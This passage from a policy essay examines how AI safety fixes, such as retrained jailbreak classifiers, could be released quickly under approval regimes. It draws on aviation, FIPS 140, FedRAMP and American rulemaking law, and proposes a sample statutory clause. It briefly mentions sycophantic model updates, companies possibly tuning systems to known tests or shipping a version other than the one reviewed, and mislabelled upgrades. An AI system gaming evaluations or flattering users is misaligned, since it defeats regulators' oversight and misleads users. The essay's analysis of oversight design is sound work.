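Rollback should be even quicker for an AI model that runs on the company's own servers, because nobody has to visit thousands of machines. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update. But rollback works only if the company has kept an earlier version without the flaw. A developer whose model has had the flaw since launch is more like Boeing, which had no earlier version of the 737 MAX without MCAS to return to.

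An earlier AI version may also lack defences against jailbreaks discovered since its review. L103+ lacked a protection too, but one needed only in a fairly rare flight situation, whereas attackers search for gaps in an AI model's defences and share what they find. Earlier approval is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft, and a rollback clause has to allow for that.

The slow approval of new flight software is a poor guide to how long an AI fix should take. Boeing's redesign affected the controls of an aircraft in flight, where passengers could die before anyone reversed a mistake. A company can try a retrained classifier on a small share of requests and switch it off within minutes if it blocks too much. The comparison is closer for AI that controls physical equipment, or for safeguards that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, where a single failure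 could cause irreversible harm.

When a model is retrained, AI reviewers also lack change impact analysis, one of the tools that make aviation reviews manageable. Engineers can trace which parts of a flight control program use a changed piece of data and limit their new tests to those parts. They can do something similar for a classifier that is separate from the model, by checking which requests it receives and what happens to the ones it blocks. But retraining a model's weights can alter any of its answers, so there would be no clear limit on what to retest.

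Aviation's severity levels carry over better to AI. A regulator could demand more testing of a safeguard against cyberattacks than of a filter for swearing, even if both were classifiers of the same size. But severity is harder to predict for a general chatbot than for an aircraft computer with one defined job. A company rating the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release might well have put it near the bottom of the scale.

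In both industries, the power to stop a product's use changes how much harm a delayed fix can do. While the 737 MAX was grounded, a longer review cost airlines money but put no more passengers at risk from MCAS. Suspending Fable 5 likewise prevented further risk from the jailbreak that Amazon found. However, users of a suspended model may switch to an open-weight model with no working safeguards, whereas airline passengers usually fly on another certified aircraft.

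Aviation also offers a better model for writing such an order. EASA's emergency directive was three pages long and named the faulty software, the version that could replace it and the deadline for airlines to act. Airlines knew on the first evening how to return each aircraft to service. The order against Fable 5 gave Anthropic no comparable description of an acceptable repair.

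## Whether a review rule would go out of date and block fixes

Critics of technology regulation often warn that rules go out of date soon after they take effect. This warning combines two claims. The first is that an agency stops trying to update its own rule because the procedure for changing it has become too burdensome, a problem legal scholars call ossification. The second is that a rule keeps companies from changing approved products, because each approval covers one exact version and every patch creates a new version.

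Whether a review rule would go out of date is a separate question from whether it would block fixes. An agency that could rewrite its rule in a week might still require approval for every patch, while California's SB 53 would barely delay a fix even if the state never amended it.

### How an American agency changes a rule

Congress usually leaves the details of regulation to an agency, which sets them in legally binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule with a short explanation. Companies or groups that the rule harms can sue, and a court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary or capricious". Grab and Noll (2023) note that repealing a rule or moving its compliance deadline also triggers notice-and-comment requirements, and that the agency must explain why it changed course.

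In the early 1970s, federal appeals courts began to demand much more from agencies than a short explanation. Under "hard look" review, an agency must give detailed reasons, consider alternatives and justify any departure from its past decisions. Most scholars think the Supreme Court endorsed a version of this in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) explains that the reasons must be the ones the agency had when it acted, so its lawyers can't save the rule with a sensible argument they think of later. An AI regulator that guessed at a computing threshold would have trouble defending it in court, even if later evidence showed that the number was a good one.

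### The case that rulemaking has ossified

McGarity (1992) argued in the classic account, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, that the courts, Congress and the White House had each added procedures and analyses until agencies took far longer to make rules, abandoned proposals or turned to methods that gave the public less say. Two agencies that once issued rules in six months to two years were taking more than five years.

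In 1995, Richard Pierce, another law professor, reasoned that an agency will make few rules if each takes five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours and then has only an even chance of surviving in court (quoted in Yackee and Yackee, 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*).

The best-known evidence comes from car safety. Mashaw and Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), studied the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Congress set up in 1966 mainly to write safety standards for new cars. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. In 1972, a court threw out most of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not described the crash-test dummies precisely enough.

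The courts were much more willing to uphold recalls. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, and by the mid-1980s the agency had mostly stopped making rules. The shift from rules to recalls was bad for safety, since a later government survey attributed only 2.4% of accidents to vehicle failure.

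An AI regulator that retreated in the same way would stop setting standards for safeguards and act only after a model had failed, much as the US government did with Fable 5. That would weaken protection against new dangers but would not necessarily slow safety fixes, because a regulator that orders a recall requires the company to make a repair.

### What the counts of rules show

Yackee and Yackee tested the theory on the Department of the Interior, which regulates subjects from endangered species to mining. They chose it because its main agencies predated the supposed change. They collected the rules it proposed through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990, matched the proposals to 2,718 final rules and compared the period up to 1975 with the years after it.

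| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a final rule from the National Park Service | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the growth came from new laws. For instance, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect under the Endangered Species Act of 1973.

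Rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that it became too slow. Fewer than 1% of the rules took five years or more. They also think the public may have gained from the extra time, since agencies often dismissed all the comments on early rules in a single sentence.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started measuring too late, because agencies do much of the work before publishing a proposal. In a study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the work before the proposal took an average of four years, compared with a year and a half from proposal to final rule. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and concluded that most of its rules probably took six to eight years.

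This estimate is too high. It assumes two years between a rule's proposal and its completion, but about 90% of Interior's later rules were finished within that time, and well over half took less than a year. At the EPA's ratio, a rule finished a year after its proposal would take about three years and eight months in total. That ratio may not apply, since the EPA rules were about toxic air pollution and needed a lot of scientific work.

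Pierce's other main objection is stronger. He argues that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, so a count made up mostly of routine rules will miss it. Any rule setting out which AI models need approval would belong to the high-stakes group. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledge that their data can't capture rules an agency was afraid to propose.

Pierce suggests judging delay by the deadlines that Congress sets, and cites a 1985 study which found that the EPA had met only 17% of its 328 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. Missed deadlines may also mean that Congress was unrealistic, but they suggest that a deadline in an AI law may not be enough to keep the rules current.

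*Ossification's demise* (Johnson 2008) examines more contentious rules, those of the EPA from 2001–2005. They took an average of 1.5 to 2 years from proposal to completion, and the most economically important ones were no slower than the rest. However, opponents challenged 75% of those important rules in court, and most studies that Johnson reviewed found that courts strike down 30% to 40% of the rules they examine. At those rates, courts would strike down 22% to 30% of the EPA's most important rules, which is a serious risk but well below the even chance that Pierce had assumed. Johnson warns that the EPA may have looked quick because it avoided the most contentious subjects.

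Government-wide studies also give the theory little support. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that extra procedural requirements did not generally slow rules down and may have sped some up, though the benefit shrank or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

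### What happens after a court rejects a rule

A defeat in court may set an agency back less than the theory implies. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, followed what happened to rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Yackee and Yackee report that in 56 of 61 cases the agency eventually got all or part of what it wanted, often by explaining the same rule better. Jordan still thinks the prospect of court review may discourage agencies from attempting complex rules.

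A court can also return a rule to the agency without cancelling it. Daugirdas (2018) discusses the argument that this makes agencies less afraid of ambitious rules, because losing in court does less damage. Suppose an AI regulator requires approval for every update, then amends its rule to exempt safety fixes, and a court finds its explanation for the change inadequate. If the court cancels the amendment, the old rule returns and companies have to hold their fixes for approval again. Companies can keep releasing fixes without waiting if the court leaves the amendment in force while the agency writes a better explanation.

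### The dispute over car safety

Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, disputed the car safety story, telling a Senate subcommittee that NHTSA had never abandoned rulemaking. Its safety rules filled 218 pages in 1976 and 572 in 2002. After adjusting for inflation, they added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001. The recall figures were also overstated, because they included recalls that manufacturers had begun themselves. Coglianese thought the agency may have slowed down for ordinary reasons, such as smaller budgets, weaker public support and having already written about 50 basic standards.

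Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), accept that rulemaking recovered but argue that the early rules tried to force carmakers to develop technology they didn't want, while the later ones mostly required what carmakers were already installing. In 2005, when Congress took up accidents involving reversing cars, rear-view cameras were available on 5% of cars. By the time NHTSA finished its rule in 2014, they were standard or optional on 85%. In 2009, the agency proposed a rule on power windows that it expected to have no costs or benefits, because every affected car already complied.

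This also explains why carmakers rarely sued. NHTSA faced 17 court challenges to its rules in its first 20 years and seven in the next 30, none of them from a major manufacturer. Recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation rose from an average of 3.9 million vehicles a year before 1986 to 8.2 million afterwards, so manufacturers' own recalls don't account for the whole increase in recalls.

Drivers and Congress were obstacles too. The 1972 decision left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Supporters thought it could save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974. An AI safeguard that blocks too many harmless requests could provoke a similar reaction.

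The two sides measure different things. Coglianese shows that the agency kept producing rules, and Mashaw and Harfst show that it stopped leading the industry. An AI regulator under the same pressures would probably adopt the tests that the largest companies already run. Its rule would delay those companies little at first but would become outdated whenever they found better tests.

### Recent court decisions

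In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Bolinder (2026) stresses in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that courts should still review an agency's policy choices deferentially, and warns that judges may now replace those choices with their own.

The decision gives Congress a reason to word a trigger carefully. If a law requires review of any "substantially modified" model and doesn't define the phrase, a court will decide what it means, and the agency can't adopt a different meaning when the technology changes. If the law expressly authorises the agency to define the phrase, the agency has much more room to revise the definition.

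Agencies also keep losing in court because judges find their reasoning inadequate. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost a case over a rule on share buybacks, even though Phillips and Moffa (2026) think it had studied the problem and designed a tailored solution. Old rules have become easier to challenge too. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027.

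### How an outdated rule could catch a fix

An outdated rule slows safety fixes only if it applies to them. A computing threshold could cover them by accident. Suppose a law requires approval for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and counts every round of training. A model trained with 9.99 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is exempt. If its developer then uses another 0.02 × 10<sup>24</sup> to retrain it and close a jailbreak, the total passes the threshold and the repaired model needs approval. The developer would be better off leaving the weights alone and relying on a classifier to block the jailbreak, even if retraining would work better.

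A fixed threshold would also apply to the wrong models over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and avoid review. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models would cross the threshold and need review, so any fixes in the queue would wait longer.

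An outdated test can block a fix more directly. Suppose a rule requires every new classifier to do at least as well as the last one on a list of jailbreaks from 2027. By 2029, attackers are using different jailbreaks, and a company builds a classifier that stops them but does slightly worse on the old list. The company can't ship the better classifier until the agency changes the list. Rules that specify a design can also block fixes. The check that Cunningham and colleagues built, which reads a model's internal signals, wouldn't count toward a requirement to scan the text of each request.

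### Encryption software under FIPS 140

FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, is the clearest example of a rule that stops products from changing. These modules are the software or hardware that encrypts data, and federal agencies encrypting sensitive unclassified information must use ones validated under the standard. A private laboratory tests each module, then a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results and issues a certificate.

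The certificate covers a specific version. If the maker patches code inside the module, the patched version generally isn't validated until the maker gets the certificate updated. An agency then has to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that doesn't meet the rule.

In December 2013, the developers of OpenSSL, a free encryption program used across the web, announced that one of the random number generators in their validated module didn't work at all. They left it broken because fixing it would have meant going through validation again, and apparently nobody was using it. Four months later, a much more dangerous OpenSSL flaw became public. Heartbleed let attackers read data from servers' memory. The flawed code was outside the validated module, so the developers could patch it at once without affecting the module's validation certificate.

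How quickly a company can ship a fix therefore depends partly on what the regulator counts as part of the approved product. An approval that covered only the model's weights would leave the company free to retrain a classifier, but one that covered the whole system, as the one Belfield proposes might, would not.

Makers of cryptographic modules have also faced long queues. In 2023 and 2024, they often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory had submitted its report. NIST has tried several remedies:

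- A shorter revalidation covers patches for publicly listed vulnerabilities, with tests limited mainly to what the patch affects.
- Interim certificates, which NIST issued after a lighter review to reduce the backlog, last two years instead of the usual five.
- Software now runs the tests of individual encryption algorithms, and NIST is working to automate more of the process.

The shorter revalidation helps most with urgent repairs, but a patched module still needs a laboratory's work and a government decision before it counts as validated. Interim certificates let more products through with less scrutiny.

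FIPS 140 also shows how updating an outdated rule can cause delays. NIST issued the second version of the standard in 2001 and didn't replace it until 2019. The replacement then added to the queue, because makers needed new certificates for products that already had old ones. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day certificates under the second version could remain active. An AI regulator that updated its tests and made every company requalify could delay fixes in the same way, unless existing approvals stayed valid during the change.

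### Cloud services under FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has moved from requiring approval for major changes towards requiring notification. Under its older procedure, a company that planned a "significant change" to an authorised service had to describe the change, analyse its effect on security and get an agency official's approval first. Ordinary patches didn't count as significant changes, and companies had to fix high-risk vulnerabilities within 30 days. But a larger security improvement, such as a new login system, might have to wait for approval.

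In July 2024, the White House budget office told FedRAMP to let cloud companies update their services without advance approval, provided the government still got the information it needed. These companies change their software constantly, and an approval process designed for occasional upgrades had discouraged them from offering agencies the version that other customers used.

FedRAMP published its new notification standard in 2025. It sorts changes by their effect on the service:

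| Type of change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Routine and recurring, such as ordinary patching | No special notice |
| Adaptive: a modest change to existing features | Notify within ten business days after finishing |
| Transformative: a major change to how the service works or its risks | Notify 30 business days before starting, again shortly before, and afterwards |
| A change to the service's security category | Go through a new assessment |

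In an emergency, a company can make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork. Without that exception, such a fix would have to wait about six weeks.

A January 2025 FedRAMP policy also addresses the conflict over encryption. Under certain conditions, it lets cloud companies run a patched encryption module before NIST has validated the patch. In effect, FedRAMP decided that a known flaw was a greater risk than an unvalidated patch.

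The new standard removes a formal wait, but its effect on repair times is hard to measure. Individual agencies handled the old approvals, so there is no common record of how long they took. Agencies also can no longer stop a harmful change beforehand and have to rely on reading the notices and reacting in time.

### Ways to keep a rule adjustable

The easiest tool is guidance, in which an agency explains how it intends to apply a rule. Guidance isn't legally binding, so the agency can usually revise it without notice and comment. The FDA's four questions about software changes are an example, though Congress forced the agency to withdraw an earlier attempt to update its advice. However, companies often treat guidance as binding because the agency that wrote it will decide their applications. They may have had no formal chance to object to the guidance, and may find it hard to challenge in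 court.

McGarity and others feared that agencies would use guidance to avoid proper rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee cite Connor Raso, who counted documents from five agencies between 1996 and 2006 and found only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred rules. The count relied on what agencies listed on their own websites, so it may have missed some.

The Administrative Procedure Act's good-cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The FAA used it when it ordered airlines to repair their A320s. An AI regulator could use it to suspend a test that was blocking a fix during an attack. But the people affected get no say before the rule binds them, and courts read the exception narrowly, especially when the agency's own delay caused the emergency.

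Agencies often combine the exception with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. The comments let an agency correct mistakes, but it has little reason to answer them quickly once its rule is in force, and some interim rules stay in place for years. Congress could require an interim rule on AI to lapse after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version.

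A law can also leave the technical details to an expert body. NIST kept updating the list of approved encryption methods and the testing instructions during the 18 years before it replaced the second version of FIPS 140. CAISI could maintain the thresholds and tests for an AI law in the same way. But specialists could end up making political choices, such as how many harmless requests a safeguard may block. In private standards bodies, many of those specialists work for the companies that the rule covers. Federal rules that adopt a private standard generally refer to one fixed edition. This keeps the agency in charge, but the rule can still go out of date.

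Finally, a rule can have an expiry date, which forces the agency to reconsider it. The date has to allow for how long rulemaking takes. The 90 EPA rulemakings in the study that Pierce cited took an average of about five and a half years from the start of work to the final rule. At that pace, an agency with a three-year rule would have to begin the replacement more than two years before the original took effect. If it finished late, review would lapse for dangerous new models as well as for fixes, so companies that disliked the rule could end it by causing delay. An expiry date is safer for a single threshold or test than for the whole rule, if the law also specifies what replaces that threshold or test when the agency misses the date.

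## How to write a fast route for safety fixes

A law that requires approval for new AI models can still let companies fix models already in use. Its drafters have to decide how much the regulator checks before a fix reaches users. They also have the harder task of defining "safety fix" narrowly enough that a company can't release a more capable model under that label.

### Six options

Suppose again that a company learns of a jailbreak on the first of the month and has a tested classifier ready on the fifteenth. The first option in the table requires the least review before release. The five-day limit is invented.

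| Option | When the classifier ships | What can stop a bad fix |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | The 15th | The company's own tests |
| Ship and notify | The 15th | A regulator who reads the notice and objects |
| Ship while review proceeds | The 15th | Government tests that finish after release |
| Approval in advance | The 15th, if the plan covers it | Tests set out in the plan |
| Priority queue with a five-day limit | By the 20th | Government tests before release |
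| Emergency permission | The day an official agrees | The official's quick judgement |

A full exemption suits changes that only take something away, such as switching off a tool. The nearest AI proposal, Anthropic's June framework, would require a new system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) only for a model that is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A fix that strengthens a safeguard would not need a new card. However, under an exemption, the regulator may never hear about a change that a company has mislabelled.

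Abraham and Bucknall would let companies ship changes to prompts, classifiers and routing first, then log them within a fixed period. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI that government agencies use in their decisions. An agency that materially changed its model would update a file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Notification works for a fix that a company can undo in minutes, provided somebody reads the notices, and a company that closed gaps as fast as Sangfor would send more than 80 of them a year.

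*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for licensing frontier models that borrows from aircraft certification, has the clearest proposal for releasing fixes during review. A company that wanted to train its model further against a new threat would notify the regulator and keep the model in service while the regulator ran a sample of tests that depended on how significant the change was. A company that altered a model before its first approval would instead have to repeat a large share of the tests. The FDA's "changes being effected" procedure works on the same principle but excludes software. Releasing a fix during review is a poor option if the fix could do irreversible harm before the tests finish.

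Approval in advance, as in the FDA's predetermined change control plans, suits repairs that a company makes repeatedly, such as retraining the same classifier on each new batch of jailbreaks. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that companies could adopt the EU's version voluntarily for any AI system. One risk is that training the same model twice by the same method can give different results. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the FDA recommends that companies record any change that fails its tests and not release it. Without that record, a company could keep retraining until a version passed by luck. If a poor method passes one time in five, it has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

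Nobody seems to have proposed a separate queue for AI fixes with a time limit and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses it. The closest thing is the 30-day period in the June executive order, which is voluntary and applies to new models, although Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that companies may find it close to mandatory in practice. A separate queue suits retrained weights, which take longer to check. The time limit gives developers no protection if a missed deadline counts as refusal. Counting it as approval is the better default for a fix, because the existing flaw is known and the fix might not introduce a new one, but an overloaded regulator may then reject files as incomplete to avoid the deadline. Priority also helps only while few submissions have it, as the earlier queue calculation showed.

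Emergency permission is for attacks already under way. Under annawang's proposal for waiting periods before internal use, an auditor could release a named version early. The person who has to agree may delay a fix because they are asleep, or because they expect more blame for approving a harmful fix than for taking another day.

Most emergency powers in AI proposals are meant to stop a model rather than speed up a fix. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The blueprint would also halt deployment while a company and the government disputed whether a safeguard was adequate. If the disputed safeguard is a fix, the law has to specify which version of the model, if any,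 stays online in the meantime, because halting only the repaired version would leave users with the flawed one.

### Three ways to define a fix

A definition by purpose covers any change the developer makes to stop a harmful behaviour. This matches what most people mean by a fix, but a developer's claim about its purpose is hard to disprove. A model that reasons better may also recognise more jailbreaks, so a developer could honestly describe a large upgrade as a safety improvement. If developers had to record the flaw, with a working example, before shipping the fix, it would be harder for them to invent a safety purpose afterwards.

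A rule might define safety fixes by which part of the system changes, exempting changes to prompts and classifiers but sending new weights to review. An inspector can apply such a rule in minutes, but it could miss risky changes. A few lines of prompt caused Grok's antisemitic posts, and a company can make a model more capable without changing its weights by connecting new tools or allowing more computing for each answer.

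Defining a safety fix by its measured effect means comparing the system before and after the change. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites the EU's Code of Practice as a starting point, because it has a lighter procedure for "safely derived models". If the same idea were applied to updates, a company would not need a new assessment for a change that neither added capabilities nor weakened safety features. The company would have to show that the change had no effect beyond the fix.

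Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, built a test for this. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of request the update should affect. It publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code computed from the text, so that it can't redraw the boundary later. Afterwards, the old and new versions both handle a sample of real requests, and the developer calculates:

leakage = requests outside the declared scope with a changed decision ÷ all requests outside the scope

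If 900 sampled requests fall outside the scope and the two versions disagree on 45 of them, leakage is 5%. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the test can use ordinary traffic.

Most of the trained updates leaked badly, meaning they changed many decisions outside their declared scope. When an update was meant to teach a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were inside that scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions outside its scope, but accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement. Training the new version to match the old one's decisions on ordinary requests cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of update. A few hundred to a few thousand requests were then enough to prove that leakage was below 5% for many of those updates, though one of the two main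 models lost part of its small medical gain.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions. The method should also suit classifiers, which make a similarly simple decision to block or allow. It didn't work for open-ended chat, where merely processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, and no update passed. Even an unmodified chatbot therefore couldn't meet a legal requirement that a fix leave all other answers unchanged. The law has to name the effects that matter, such as help with biological weapons, and set a margin for each. A low leakage figure isn't enough by itself, because the few changed answers could be the dangerous ones.

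### The triggers in *Silent Updates*

Abraham and Bucknall combine effects and parts in three triggers, each with its own duty. They intend these triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change".

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
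| Behavioural drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts, such as how reliably they follow a requested format | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to prompts, classifiers, routing, tools or similar parts | Log the change within a fixed period |

Under this scheme, a company couldn't avoid the capability trigger by calling an upgrade a fix. But a repair that stops a jailbreak is meant to change what the model refuses. Anthropic's June repair to Fable 5 would have set off the component trigger, and it might have set off the capability trigger too if the fixed tests included similar requests. Full re-evaluation would then have delayed a stronger safeguard. A drafter can avoid this by requiring only a log entry for changes that make a model refuse harmful requests more often, and full evaluation for changes that make it refuse them less often.

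The regulator also has to check which model a company runs, since none of the nine companies in the study let outsiders confirm that it was the one described in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers connect to dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't link the two sets of names. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had tested, but customers still had to trust that its servers ran that version.

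One researcher did the scoring and a colleague audited the evidence. They used only public information, so the result doesn't show that the companies swapped models, and a government inspector could see far more. The technology for checking which version a company is using already exists. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents. Under a fast route, companies could register hashes for the weights, prompts and classifiers of each reviewed system and each fix. Otherwise a company could submit one version for testing and ship another, which *Certified Safe* counts among the hardest enforcement problems.

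A fix may also miss some users because several companies can sell access to one model. Amazon's cloud service still listed Claude 3 Haiku 143 days after Anthropic had retired the model from its own service. Microsoft adds its own content filters to OpenAI's models. A rule should require the company issuing a fix to report which services have received it.

### A sample clause

The clause below limits the fast route to changes meant to improve safety, uses their measured effects to keep upgrades out, and sets the waiting time according to which part of the system they change. The time limits are examples.

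> A developer may release a safety fix without prior approval, but if the fix involves new weights, the developer must first send the Agency its test results and wait ten working days, and may not release the weights if the Agency objects with reasons. A safety fix is a change that aims to stop a harmful behaviour, or a way around a safeguard, that the developer has logged with a working example. It must contain no unrelated change and, compared with the last version the Agency reviewed, must not increase a listed dangerous capability or weaken a safeguard beyond the Agency's published margins. A change meant to allow requests that the last reviewed version blocked is not a safety fix, but a developer may narrow a block it added under this section if the logged behaviour stays blocked. Before release, the developer must test whether the fix meets the limits on capabilities and safeguards.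 If the flaw threatens serious and imminent harm, the developer may change a prompt, a classifier or access first and finish the tests within 72 hours. The developer must release the fix in stages, be able to undo it, and notify the Agency within 24 hours of release. The Agency may test any fix and order the developer to correct or replace it. Knowingly mislabelling a change is an offence.

The next table compares the clause with simpler rules that use only one definition.

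| Change | By purpose | By part, with prompts and classifiers exempt | By effect on dangerous requests | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency prompt edit | Fix | Fix | Unknown until tests finish | Ships at once if harm is imminent |
| Classifier retrained against a jailbreak | Fix | Fix | Fix | Ships after the company's tests |
| Further training of the weights | Fix, if that is the aim | Not a fix | Depends on the results | Waits up to ten working days |
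| Anthropic's August biology change | Arguable | Fix | Possibly a fix | Ordinary review |

The clause allows some tests to come afterwards because an emergency prompt edit takes hours to write, and a full set of tests could take longer. The company still has to finish the tests within three days, since a new prompt can affect any conversation. If the flaw is real but not urgent, as OpenAI might have judged GPT-4o's sycophancy, the tests come first. The edit that broke Grok would not have qualified, because xAI restored the old instructions by accident rather than to fix a logged flaw.

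The retrained classifier passes easily if it resembles Anthropic's June repair, even though that repair raised more false alarms. The clause sets no limit on false alarms because a crude block may be the best protection available on the first day. Paragraph 2 then lets the company narrow the block without asking for approval. Without that permission, companies might hesitate to use broad blocks in an emergency. The notice should still include the false-alarm rate so the regulator can press a company that leaves a crude block in place for months.

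A capability upgrade could most easily pass as a fix when a company trains the weights further. The company might train on examples of refused cyberattack requests and, in the same run, on thousands of hard programming problems. Paragraph 1(b) excludes the programming problems, and the capability tests should reveal a large gain if the company includes them anyway. The leakage results suggest that unintended changes are harder to rule out. Ten working days is enough for the regulator to run selected tests, and the company can put a classifier in front of the model in the meantime. If the Agency objects, the company keeps the classifier and revises the training.

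Anthropic's August change, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, is the hardest of the four to classify. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 now answers more everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret lab results, but still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) calls the change both a loosening and a "fix", and both descriptions are fair. Some people couldn't get an explanation of their symptoms before, and the change solved much of that problem.

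A broad definition by purpose might therefore let the change through, if the law counted excessive blocking as a harmful behaviour. A definition by part certainly would, and even a definition by effect might, because Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use requests could serve good or harmful ends). But the 85% figure counts diverted requests and doesn't show how many dangerous ones now get through.

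The old block also had a wide safety margin, and such a test could miss the value of that margin. With a narrower one, a jailbreak that once unlocked only harmless answers could unlock dangerous ones. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so a mistake could be catastrophic. People waiting for the change could still get answers from the weaker model. Of the four changes, this one has the best case for review before release.

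Strict rules on loosening safeguards may, however, lead a company to launch with a narrow safeguard because it expects a long wait to narrow a broader one later. It would have less reason to do so if it could submit its plan for narrowing the safeguard along with the original model. The regulator could then approve in advance both the new boundary and the tests that the later classifier must pass.

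### Safeguards around the route

The company needs a way to undo a bad fix, but going back to the old version brings back the original flaw. Airbus's rollback of the A320 software likewise removed the protections the newer version had added. A plan for reversing an AI fix should therefore include a stopgap, such as a broad block or a suspended feature, while engineers try again.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted only after its faulty update, limits how many people a bad fix can reach. Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them through a new classifier. If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 500, staff should see about 20 wrong blocks in the first hour. Staging is less useful for finding attacks that the classifier misses. During the first hour, an attacker can also retry until a request reaches the old classifier. A company should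 move through the stages faster when people are already exploiting the flaw.

The log has to list every change, because companies' own explanations leave a lot out. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. By a lenient standard, which accepted a vague mention, they missed 30% of all material changes. An AI system did the first round of coding, and the study covered policies rather than models, so the percentages may not carry over to model updates. They do suggest that a log with only a general justification would omit the changes a regulator most needs to see.

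The regulator doesn't have to review every fix afterwards. If it tests a random tenth of them and a company mislabels 20 changes in a year, the chance of testing at least one mislabelled change is about 88%. The tests must also be good enough to detect the mislabelling. Companies can tune their systems to known tests, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones. *Certified Safe* suggests keeping secret which of a company's experiments the regulator will repeat. The regulator should compare each fix with the last version it reviewed, as the FDA has device makers do. Otherwise, four updates that each stay within a 5% leakage limit could together change up to 20% of decisions outside their declared scopes.

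Penalties should depend on intent. If an honest mistake brought the same fine as a deliberately false label, cautious companies would send every fix to ordinary review. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required tests and disclosures, and its civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Fines are better than banning a company from the fast route, because a ban would make its users wait longer for real fixes. The framework also protects whistleblowers, who may matter more than any test. Software that Volkswagen installed in 11 million vehicles reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. *Certified Safe* recounts how regulators learned the truth when an employee told them, against supervisors' instructions.

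### Signs that the route is failing

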